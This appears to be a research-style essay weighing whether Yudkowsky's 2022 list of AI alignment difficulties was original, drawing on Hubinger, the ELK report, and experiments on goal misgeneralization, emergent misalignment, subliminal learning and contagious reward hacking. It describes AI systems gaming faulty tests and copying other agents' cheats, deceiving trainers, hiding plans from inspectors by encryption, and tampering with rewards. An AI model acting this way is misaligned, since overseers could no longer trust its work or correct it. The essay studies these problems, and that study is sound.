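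Yudkowsky had also made success at the challenge hard to interpret. He wrote in it that he had invented nearly every principle of this kind himself, but that ideas on the level of low impact had always seemed "cheap to me to propose" and much harder to solve. If so, a list of such ideas is weak evidence of a rare ability, whoever writes it. One reader doubted that he had been the first to propose low impact. Another asked how he could dismiss tests and still treat the absence of other lists like his as important evidence. That objection seems right, because item 41 is itself a test, on a topic Yudkowsky had chosen, that nobody knew they were taking.

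The replies tested flaw-finding better than the entries did. The reader who wanted an AI to prefer actions it could undo imagined a robot putting a strawberry on the bottom plate of a stack. Smashing the other plates is harder to undo than moving them, so the robot should move them. The reader compared the result with a world in which the robot had done nothing, because a robot that tried to prevent every change since it received the order might cool the world to absolute zero, which is very close to Yudkowsky's frozen universe. The reader also admitted that the rule might favour a robot that delivers the strawberry and then convinces its owner that it hasn't.

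Other people soon found more problems. The robot could ignore its owner until the owner gave up and moved the strawberry, and count that as success. A careful robot might go on to serve another 5,000 strawberries and then work as a cook, and so have more impact overall than the plate-smasher. These people didn't need to have written the 2022 list to find such problems, although they did have a specific proposal to examine.

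A fair version of the challenge would set the scoring rules before anyone wrote an entry and give everyone the same notice. As one commenter said, the people best able to answer tend to be busy, and a day gives them little time. Judges who disagree with each other about alignment would read all the entries, including Yudkowsky's, without names. People other than Yudkowsky would choose some of the topics. If Yudkowsky were no better than nine rivals, he would have a one in ten chance of coming first on a single topic, but only a one in a thousand chance of coming first on three.

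Asking entrants for flaws instead of safeguards would help even more. The organisers could describe training schemes with serious flaws that experiments had already revealed but few people knew about, and see who predicted them, so the result wouldn't depend on anyone's taste. This would only cover flaws that appear in weaker systems, and Yudkowsky is most worried about the ones that don't. The organisers would also have to decide how to handle help from AI, which was unusual when one entrant used it in 2022.

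### Practice

Yudkowsky doesn't know how to teach the ability, but the strawberry exchange suggests an exercise in which one person proposes a safeguard and others try to break it. Christiano's organisation already worked like this. In its ELK report, a "builder" proposes a way to train an AI, a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail, and the builder tries again.

People plausibly get better at finding flaws with practice, as Coral claims in Yudkowsky's dialogue. But breakers know their job is to find a flaw, and someone could become an excellent breaker without learning to look for flaws unprompted. To test whether training teaches that habit, a researcher could randomly assign volunteers to train or not, wait a few months, and ask both groups a harmless question about a new, dangerous scheme, such as how much it would cost to run. The researcher would then compare how many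 people in each group answered the question and went on to point out the danger.

Random assignment matters because the people who seek out this sort of training are unusual. MATS, for instance, is a selective programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Its graduates could publish papers and find jobs because MATS chose promising people, whether or not it taught them to find flaws. And if Yudkowsky is right that the field rewards work that only looks like progress, papers and jobs are poor measures of the ability to find flaws.

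Teaching people to find flaws when prompted would be worthwhile even if they could not be taught to do it unprompted. A laboratory can require someone to look for flaws in every proposal before anyone builds it, and then it needs far fewer people who would think to look on their own.

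## Whether others had already written down the difficulties on the list

Hubinger called item 41 unfair and argued that other people had already published what was in the list. He was confident that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo (then at OpenAI) or Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had written about each core technical idea in it, though not in Yudkowsky's words. He then went through items 1 to 36 and named an earlier text for almost all of them.

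He named thirteen texts in all, and relied most on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper he co-wrote. The others included Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a series of essays on why AGI might be dangerous, and Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018), a short post on safety methods that stop working as an AI becomes more capable. Two more were his own, both from 2020: *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* and *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He also used the ELK report, since Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had covered two of the items. Six of his matches look like this:

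| Item | Yudkowsky's point in 2022 | Earlier text | Point in the earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alignment has to work on the first critical try | *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity* | Later AIs will probably be aligned only if the first advanced one is |
| 5 to 7 | A safe but weak AI does not stop other people from building a dangerous one | *An overview of 11 proposals* | A safe method has to compete with unsafe ones on cost and ability |
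| 12 | Some problems may appear only at high levels of intelligence | *Robustness to Scale* | A safety method should keep working as the AI becomes more capable |
| 16 | Training an AI towards a goal does not make it pursue that goal | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Training can produce an AI with a different goal that happens to score well |
| 18 | No reward signal reliably shows that an action was good, because an AI can fool whoever sends it | Christiano and colleagues | An AI can make the cameras show a good outcome |
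| 20 | An AI trained on human ratings learns the raters' mistakes | Christiano and colleagues | Whenever people are wrong, an AI that copies them outscores an honest one |

The matches for items 18 and 20 are very close. The match for item 3 is looser, because Yudkowsky and Hubinger reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks the first dangerous AI matters because failure would kill everyone. Hubinger thought it mattered because later AIs would probably resemble it, which could be true even if failure weren't fatal.

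Hubinger set aside items 4, 11 and 34 as answers to particular bad plans. He argued that there are far too many bad plans for anyone to have answered them all already. A commenter thought this too dismissive of item 4. Yudkowsky argues there that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because even if every powerful developer holds back, weaker ones will be able to build it later as computers and algorithms improve. Holding back therefore gives people more time but doesn't remove the deadline, which is a general point about the problem and not just an answer to one plan.

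Roughly 25 of the 36 items lead to something Hubinger wrote or helped to write. He was well placed to know what he had meant in those texts, but he may also have seen more of Yudkowsky's ideas in them than another reader would.

### A random check of three items

Hubinger then checked a sample of his own matches. He drew three random numbers from 1 to 36 and got 32, 34 and 15. He had already set item 34 aside, so he drew a replacement and got 14. He quoted the earlier text for each, and a commenter who sympathised with Yudkowsky compared the quotations with the list.

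The evidence that others had already written down a difficulty is strongest for item 14. Yudkowsky writes that some problems may first appear only when an AI is already fully dangerous, for instance when it sees a real chance to kill and replace its programmers. An earlier paper by Hubinger and his co-authors describes an AI that behaves well only to stop its makers from modifying it, and that looks for signs that this threat has passed. It lists a good opportunity to turn against the programmers as one such sign. The commenter thought the two ideas were very similar, and that the paper gave a sharp example of Yudkowsky's more general point.

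In item 15, Yudkowsky writes that an AI's abilities may grow quickly, and that many of the conditions its safety depended on may then fail at about the same time. His example is human evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants. This worked tolerably well until technology, including contraception, arrived in a burst. In the passage Hubinger quoted, Ngo argues that fast growth is likely. He points to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which went from top amateur to superhuman level quickly after a long period of development, and to humans, who became much more intelligent than chimpanzees in only a few million years.

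The commenter objected that Ngo's passage is only about speed. That is a little unfair, because Ngo begins by saying that fast progress would leave people less able to react. But having less time to react is a different problem from having many safeguards fail together. A laboratory might cope with ten failures one after another but be overwhelmed by ten at once, so Ngo's passage only partly matches the difficulty on the list.

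The commenter eventually accepted both of those, but thought Hubinger was "quite off the mark" about item 32, which concerns AIs trained to imitate what people write. Yudkowsky argues that words show only the surface of human thought, most of which never gets into any dataset, so an AI that just copies the words probably won't become powerful. If one does, he says, it will be because it contains something intelligent enough to work out what people would write, and that something won't think the way people do.

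Hubinger cited two passages from *An overview of 11 proposals*. In one, he calls it an open question whether powerful AI needs reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward). He says that if it does, it hardly matters how easy imitation is, but that an AI might learn to pursue goals just by imitating a person who already does. In the other, he thinks imitating human language will likely be competitive for general decision-making, though not for fine motor control.

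Both men ask whether imitation is enough to produce powerful AI. Yudkowsky answers that it probably isn't, while Hubinger leaned towards thinking it would be for the most economically important kinds of work. Hubinger's passages have no equivalent of Yudkowsky's last step, that really good imitation would require dangerous thinking, and this was the commenter's main complaint. The match is close enough if the earlier text only has to raise the same question, but not to support Hubinger's claim that the core ideas were already in print.

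Hubinger may have disagreed that this was a difficulty, so the failure doesn't show that he overlooked one. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called Yudkowsky's view of imitation fairly plausible but not at all obvious. He thought there was something like a 50-50 chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive, and that five years of progress in language models had raised the chance to that level.

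Three items are also too few to say much about the full table. If one match in a random sample of three fails, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad matches in the full table is about 1% to 91%.

### What Hubinger added

Yudkowsky did not dispute the table in detail. He invited Hubinger to name difficulties the list had left out, offered bonus points for any that Yudkowsky hadn't invented himself, and joked that most people don't realise how much of the field is him "wearing various trenchcoats".

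Two of Hubinger's five difficulties were about inspecting an AI. One is that verifying an AI is safe requires access to its training. A deceptive AI that understands how training changes it might behave in ways that steer those changes, so that its deceptive plans end up encrypted. Someone inspecting the finished AI could then see every number inside it and still be unable to read the plans. Access to the training would at least give them a chance to catch the deception before the AI hid it.

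A commenter objected that the AI has to decrypt its plans to use them, so an ideal inspector could find the key or reject any AI that uses encryption. The same commenter soon found the flaw in this argument, which is that no tool can always detect encryption correctly. An AI could carry a copy of any proposed tool, run it on itself, and use encryption only if the tool reports that it doesn't. Either answer from the tool would then be wrong.

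Hubinger also argued that interpretability tools, which look inside an AI to see how it works, cannot in general pick out the AIs that behave in a particular way. He based this on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. The reason is much like the encryption example. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do harm. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, does harm if the answer is "harmless", and otherwise stops, so the checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

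Hubinger had shown that no test works on every AI, but the theorem leaves room for building AIs that people can check. Hubinger noted that a laboratory can still look for a feature of the machinery that guarantees good behaviour. For example, a program with no means of using a network will never send an email. A laboratory that accepted only programs with such a feature would reject many harmless ones, but would not let a harmful one through. The theorem also covers programs with unlimited time and memory. If a neural network does a fixed amount of calculation on inputs of limited length, a tester could in principle try every input, though in practice there would be far too many.

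He gave the other three in a sentence or two each:

- Trainers who search for inputs that make an AI misbehave can never be sure they have found them all. The AI might wait for a signal that it can recognise but they cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.
- An AI that cares only about its next step can still deceive people if it cooperates with other versions of itself.
- Training an AI to have some quality, such as speed, does not give that quality to any program the AI finds for itself. An AI in a hurry may take the first program that does the job, however slow that program is.

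Yudkowsky encouraged Hubinger to turn these into a post and to keep going for as long as he could. He thought many people would benefit from reading 100 difficulties of this less central kind.

Yudkowsky also never directly argues for the more basic claim that an AGI would try to kill people, which the commenter who defended item 4 complained about. In the preamble, Yudkowsky says he assumes readers already know why a capable AI could have almost any goal, and why almost any goal would give it a reason to seek power.

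### The ten difficulties in the ELK report

Christiano compared the whole list with the ELK report, which had come out six months earlier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty of ELK as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people like. Some sequences stop a thief, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone, and the problem is getting it to report this.

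The obvious approach is to add a part that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would get all of these right. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and in those cases nobody has reliable answers to train with.

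In a footnote, Christiano listed ten difficulties from the report but did not say which overlapped with Yudkowsky's. Four have fairly clear counterparts. Two are the sensor tampering and copied mistakes in the table above. The other two are that an AI can tamper in ways that people would never recognise (items 30 and 36), and that some bad actions have no consequences people can understand until many years later, which is close to item 29.

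The remaining six difficulties have weaker counterparts or none, so Christiano's estimate of about half seems fair. One of the six is Hubinger's point about an AI in a hurry, so both men named the same omission. They knew each other's work, so they did not find it independently, but the overlap does suggest that the difficulty mattered to people other than its author.

Another of the six difficulties is that human science may be too slow to keep up with an AI. Christiano and colleagues arrive at this difficulty through the builder and breaker game. The builder first proposes that a person should operate the vault and try to trick other people, since the operator knows what happened and can supply correct answers. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a very careful person who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would pass the training but miss an attack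 that uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder then proposes that AI assistants should speed up science until people understand what the vault's AI understands. But the vault's AI learned through gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a neural network to improve its predictions and doesn't have to produce anything people can follow. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts how proteins fold, which might cost far less to train than one that can also explain why. If a safe method costs much more than an unsafe one, people will use the unsafe one. On a limited budget, even the best-assisted scientists may therefore be unable to understand some of what the AI has learned. A reporter that simulates those scientists would look perfectly honest in training, but would fail to report any tampering that relied on knowledge the scientists lacked.

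Another new difficulty is that the dishonest reporter may be the simpler one, and training can favour simple solutions. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs a kind of dictionary from the AI's concepts to human ones. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the translator while the dictionary is small. But the dictionary may grow as the AI becomes more advanced, because an AI that thinks in terms of atoms needs a much longer definition of "a person in the room" than one that thinks in terms of solid objects. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so once the dictionary is bigger, the same preference favours the human simulator.

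Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. They imagine an AI that tracks every cell, and humans who see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so patterns with twice as many cells need twice as much storage. The humans' rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

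These are reasons why particular ways of making an AI honest would fail, and several of Yudkowsky's items are of the same kind. In item 35, for example, he explains why setting AIs to check one another would stop working. If a supporter of his objected that these reasons are narrower than his items, the objection would not hold for those several.

Yudkowsky also deserves more credit for some of this than the comparison suggests. Christiano and colleagues wrote that MIRI's researchers deserve significant credit for their interest in the problem long before them, and that an earlier essay by Yudkowsky discusses essentially the same failure as the human simulator. He had concentrated on mistakes in the training data and on the model of humans that an AI would already have, and Christiano and colleagues showed that the failure could occur without either.

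### What was new in June 2022

Very little of the list's technical content was new. Christiano and Hubinger both said so, and one of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that it contained little unpublished material. The danger Yudkowsky sees in imitation may be an exception, at least compared with the text Hubinger chose. Hubinger was looking for texts by people other than Yudkowsky, so his table shows that others had written about the ideas, but not how many of them Yudkowsky had thought of first.

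The same defender thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else was discovering new difficulties to add to the list. But Hubinger and Christiano together named about ten that Yudkowsky had left out, though he thought Hubinger's were less central.

Collecting the difficulties in one place was new. Before June 2022, a reader would have had to read thirteen separate texts, several of them long and technical, to find roughly the same ideas. The defender considered the collection the list's main value, and it probably helped a lot of readers, but collecting ideas takes different skills from finding them.

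The list stood out most for its verdict. Hubinger's overview surveys ways to build safe AI that might work. Christiano and colleagues broke every approach they described in detail, but wrote that there was not yet much reason to believe they were stuck. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved even in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Yudkowsky looked at many of the same difficulties and expected everyone to die. His admirers praised his frankness, but researchers who thought the problems might be solvable were just as frank in saying so.

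## Difficulties found outside Yudkowsky's circle and by experiment

Hubinger and Christiano knew Yudkowsky's work well, so the difficulties they wrote down are poor evidence of what people would have found without him. Sorting discoveries by how much they relied on his work gives better evidence.

| Grade | Meaning | Evidence that would place a case here |
|---|---|---|
| Separate discovery | Someone found the difficulty with no contact with Yudkowsky's work | The text is older than his, or comes from another field, uses different terms and has no link to him through colleagues |
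| Addition | Someone who knew his work was the first to see this difficulty | They cite him or worked with his colleagues, and nothing he wrote earlier contains it |
| Restatement | Yudkowsky had already described the difficulty | A dated passage of his contains it, and the later text adds only wording, rigour or a demonstration |

A missing citation does little to prove that a paper found a difficulty independently, because people in a small field share ideas in conversation. One paper can also contain independent discoveries, additions to Yudkowsky's arguments and restatements of them. Independent discoveries are the best evidence against the claim that the ability to find hard problems is rare. Additions count against Yudkowsky's doubts, in item 39, about people who needed someone else's argument to get started. Restatements show only that someone understood him.

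### Four cases from before 2022

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, is the clearest case of independent discovery. In 1960, nineteen years before Yudkowsky was born, he warned in *Science* that machines might soon act too fast for people to intervene, citing a checkers program that had learned to beat its author. People would then have to be sure that the purpose they had put into the machine was the one they really wanted, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". His example was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the scoring rules don't match what a country cares about, the machine may win on points while destroying the country. Wiener also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, and Yudkowsky used its enchanted broom decades later to explain low impact.

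Wiener assumed that the machine would at least pursue the purpose people gave it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described AIs that get around their purpose. They imagined an idealised AI that can put a program of its choosing, called a delusion box, between the world and its sensors. They argued that an AI that maximises reward would set the box to show the highest reward forever. An AI seeking a goal it recognises through its sensors would fake the goal, and one rewarded for accurate predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. In their analysis, only an AI that seeks knowledge would leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself.

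It is hard to tell whether Ring and Orseau's paper is independent of Yudkowsky's work. They presented it at a conference where he also had a paper, so they may well have known his ideas. But a program had tampered with its reward in much the same way in the early 1980s, when Yudkowsky was a small child. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko scored its own rules by the discoveries they led to, and one rule earned a high score by adding its name to discoveries that other rules had made. Reward tampering is therefore a separate discovery, made by experiment. Ring and Orseau's comparison of the four kinds of AI is probably an addition rather than a separate discovery.

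The idea of learned inner optimizers draws much more on Yudkowsky's work. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how an AI could acquire an unintended goal. Training searches for a network that scores well, and may find one that itself searches for plans that serve some goal. The paper gives the example of an AI that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a blue door.

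*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) acknowledges that earlier work had centred on Yudkowsky's concept of "optimization daemons", which it calls potentially misleading and aims to replace. MIRI paid for the research. In Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, probably from 2016, Yudkowsky describes heavy optimization producing a new optimizer, and counts humans as daemons of natural selection. He had already used the example of evolution in a 2007 essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, and he used it again in item 15 of the 2022 list. The paper's basic idea is therefore a restatement, though it may not have begun with Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *mesa optimization* page credits Wei Dai with a similar idea on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started.

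The account of how training could produce a deceptive AI has a better claim to be an addition. People had worried about deceptive AIs before, but this account explains why more training might not help. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for such deception: the AI must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, know roughly what its trainers are selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end. An AI that meets all three has a reason to score well whatever its goal is, so training may do little to correct a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that an AI may learn what its trainers want faster than training can change the AI's goal.

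The last of the four, goal misgeneralization, occurs when an AI keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. (Langosco later entered Yudkowsky's corrigibility challenge.) They trained an AI on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI skilfully ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored it. In another test, they trained an AI to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

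Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the worry to Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2016, and they based two of their experiments on suggestions from people in the field, including Hubinger. The difficulty they describe is therefore a restatement of one the field had already raised. But they also mention a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh and other reinforcement learning researchers, who had drawn the same analogy with evolution for a more optimistic purpose. Singh's group had found the mechanism but did not treat it as a danger. They observed that an AI with limited experience often does better at its real task if its designers reward it for something easier.

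The experiments also produced facts that nobody could have deduced from the argument. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an AI trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level would go for a coin anywhere. The fix is easy, but only a designer who already suspects that the AI has confused the coin with the end of the level would know to make it.

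The CoinRun AI has two parts, a critic that judges how well the game is going and an actor that chooses moves and learns from the critic. The critic had learned to give its highest ratings to positions next to the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials instead of staying beside it. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, a difficulty that appears in neither the 2022 list nor the ELK report.

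### Emergent misalignment

The goal misgeneralization experiments mostly confirmed an existing worry, but Jan Betley and colleagues came across the effect they reported in 2025 by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own habits, using models they had trained to write insecure code. When asked how aligned they were with human values, these models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were right.

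According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The trained model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. Mowshowitz reports in *On Emergent Misalignment* that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the user asked for it for a security class. Training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had some effect.

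The evidence that researchers didn't expect this is unusually good. Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, said the researchers found the real results highly surprising. Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome".

A few people had come close to predicting the result. Colin Fraser said he had predicted it, but Mowshowitz points out that Fraser had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. Another writer saw the result as evidence for the "Waluigi effect", an earlier conjecture that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. That conjecture is closer, but it gives no reason to expect insecure code to bring out the opposite character.

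Later work has shown that the effect is harder to measure than it seemed, but hasn't refuted it. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes two models trained on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. By the usual scoring, 54 of 918 coherent answers from one model were misaligned (5.9%), and 47 of 1,039 from the other (4.5%). An earlier experiment with deliberately bad code had produced a rate of about 4%. Low rates may therefore reflect the disturbance that any odd training causes, but this can't easily explain a jump from 0% to 20% that disappears when the user has a good reason to ask for the code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

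The effect also appears when nobody sets out to train a model badly. In 2025, Anthropic found that models which discover how to cheat on coding tasks during training go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, followed up on this finding.

Betley's team still needed something like the ability Yudkowsky describes. Nobody told them to ask a code-writing model about its values, and a less curious team would have just finished the original project. But they already had an odd result when they asked, and noticing an odd result is probably a more common skill than imagining one from nothing.

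### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that the student can pick up traits that have nothing to do with that output. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% when the teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

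Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had missed traces of the trait. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud answered that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell which ones were linked to the trait.

The effect works mainly when teacher and student start as the same model, and simple algebra shows why. Suppose that the teacher differs from the shared starting model by a small change Δ in its weights, and that the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on the outputs in the training data. One small step of training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

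Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the data is about. If the student began as a different model, its J would be different and the guarantee would fail. Even for identical models, the algebra doesn't show that the pull is strong enough to pass on a love of owls.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the open models it tested, subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a training method that uses less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a limited correction to them. The "rank" sets how complicated the correction can be. With a teacher model that loved wolves, student models mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

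The effect also depended on the student's instructions. One student trained with the line "You are ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when given that line, and in 1% when the line named a different model. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way for traits to spread. But they could not examine OpenAI's models, where Cloud's team had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them.

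Nothing like subliminal learning appears in the 2022 list, but it has a partial precedent outside alignment. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small network to copy a larger one's outputs on handwritten digits, using training images that included no 3s. After they adjusted one setting, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that a student network can learn more than its data seems to contain, but this one was still learning about digits from pictures of digits. The experiment therefore gave little reason to expect a preference for owls to pass from one model to another through lists of numbers.

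### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and fixed the predictions and sample sizes in advance.

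When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings worked well if they came early. When nobody objected, one planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

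Even in teams that had not yet seen any work, and so had no example of cheating to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read the sentence, 30 cheated. After Vaid removed it, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

These results may not generalise far, because one model supplied about 16,000 of the agents, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

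In this case Vaid did make a prediction, based on social psychology. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s and later research on social norms suggest that people break a rule more readily when they see others break it with approval, and Vaid expected the same of AI agents. Approval did matter a great deal, but many agents copied cheats marked as rejected, perhaps because the record contained code that passed when all their honest attempts had failed. The prediction, which owed nothing to Yudkowsky, was therefore about half right.

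Other groups had seen the phenomenon earlier in 2026. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that redefined mathematical symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fakes. The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board, but points out that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

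### Whether these difficulties are central

Pessimists can accept all these results and still deny that they matter much. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, responds this way to emergent misalignment. It treats the finding as mildly good news, because a model that turns bad all at once might also turn good all at once, and weak AIs might then be more useful than expected. But it argues that the finding has little relevance to superintelligence, because the model's learned idea of "goodness" probably only resembles real goodness, and a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

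Another pessimist has said that emergent misalignment is the kind of thing they would have predicted years ago, because they always expected training to generalise in crazy ways. This deserves only a little credit, because the prediction is so vague that it would have been equally right if training on insecure code had made GPT-4o answer everything in French. There is good evidence for the broader point that researchers can't foresee what training will do. But that point applies to Yudkowsky too, and it makes predictions made without experiments look less reliable than he needs them to be.

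Whether the new findings are "central" depends on what the word means. If central difficulties are the ones that people with Yudkowsky's ability pick out, and that ability is just the ability to pick out central difficulties, then the argument is circular and no one else's discovery could count against it.

A better definition, which doesn't depend on particular people, is that a difficulty is central if an AI able to overpower humanity would probably kill everyone even after researchers had solved all the other difficulties. Goal misgeneralization plausibly qualifies, but subliminal learning probably doesn't, because a laboratory can avoid most of it by using a different starting model for the student than the teacher's.

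The problem with this definition is that the answer depends on how finely someone divides the difficulties. A pessimist can file emergent misalignment under item 16 of the 2022 list (training an AI towards a goal does not make it pursue that goal) and say that nothing new has been found. That is fair if the pessimist applies the same standard to the list itself, but several of Yudkowsky's other technical items would then also fall under item 16, making the list considerably shorter.

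Researchers could instead ask whether a difficulty persists as AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that good and bad behaviour are tangled together in current models because the models are badly organised inside, and he would be surprised if this stayed true of a superintelligence. Mowshowitz expects the effect to grow for a while and then shrink. Experiments on successive models can test both predictions, though not up to superintelligence.

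Vaid's results from such a test varied widely between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. It is unclear whether the problem fades as models improve, because another group found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Differences in training and set-up may matter as much as capability.

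A difficulty could also count as central if it breaks many proposed alignment schemes. The experimental findings do better on this measure. Subliminal learning is a problem for any plan in which one AI writes training data for the next and a filter removes whatever looks suspicious. Contagious cheating is a problem for plans in which AIs check one another, because a third of the agents who saw the rejected work in Vaid's experiment still cheated, even though the reviewer did its job almost perfectly.

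Judges could count the schemes each difficulty breaks without knowing who found it. Evans's survey was a step toward this, since it asked researchers about results before they knew which were real. A similar survey could mix new experimental findings with items from the 2022 list and ask people who had read neither to rank them. If they consistently ranked Yudkowsky's items highest, his claim to have found the central difficulties would no longer rest on his own judgement.

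## Whether most alignment research avoids the hard problems

Researchers can know about a difficulty and still not work on it. In item 38 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky claims that most of the AI safety field is in this position, and he blames incentives. With the later steps filled in, the explanation runs like this:

1. The lethal problems are out of reach, so people who work on them have nothing to show for it.
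2. Researchers need something to show, because papers, grants and jobs depend on it.
3. They therefore pick problems on which they can visibly succeed.
4. Funders pay for more of whatever succeeded, and people without results leave.
5. Newcomers copy the people who stayed.

Yudkowsky covers the first three steps and mentions funding, and later critics added most of the rest. The account doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Even if every researcher chose a problem only for its importance, the fourth step would slowly fill the field with people working on easy problems, as long as funders can't tell important results from unimportant ones.

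Critics who think most alignment research avoids the hard problems often compare it to an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. The light stands for whatever today's models and methods let researchers measure, and the keys stand for whatever would stop a superintelligent AI from killing everyone. The comparison is imperfect because the man knows where he lost his keys, while alignment researchers disagree about where to look.

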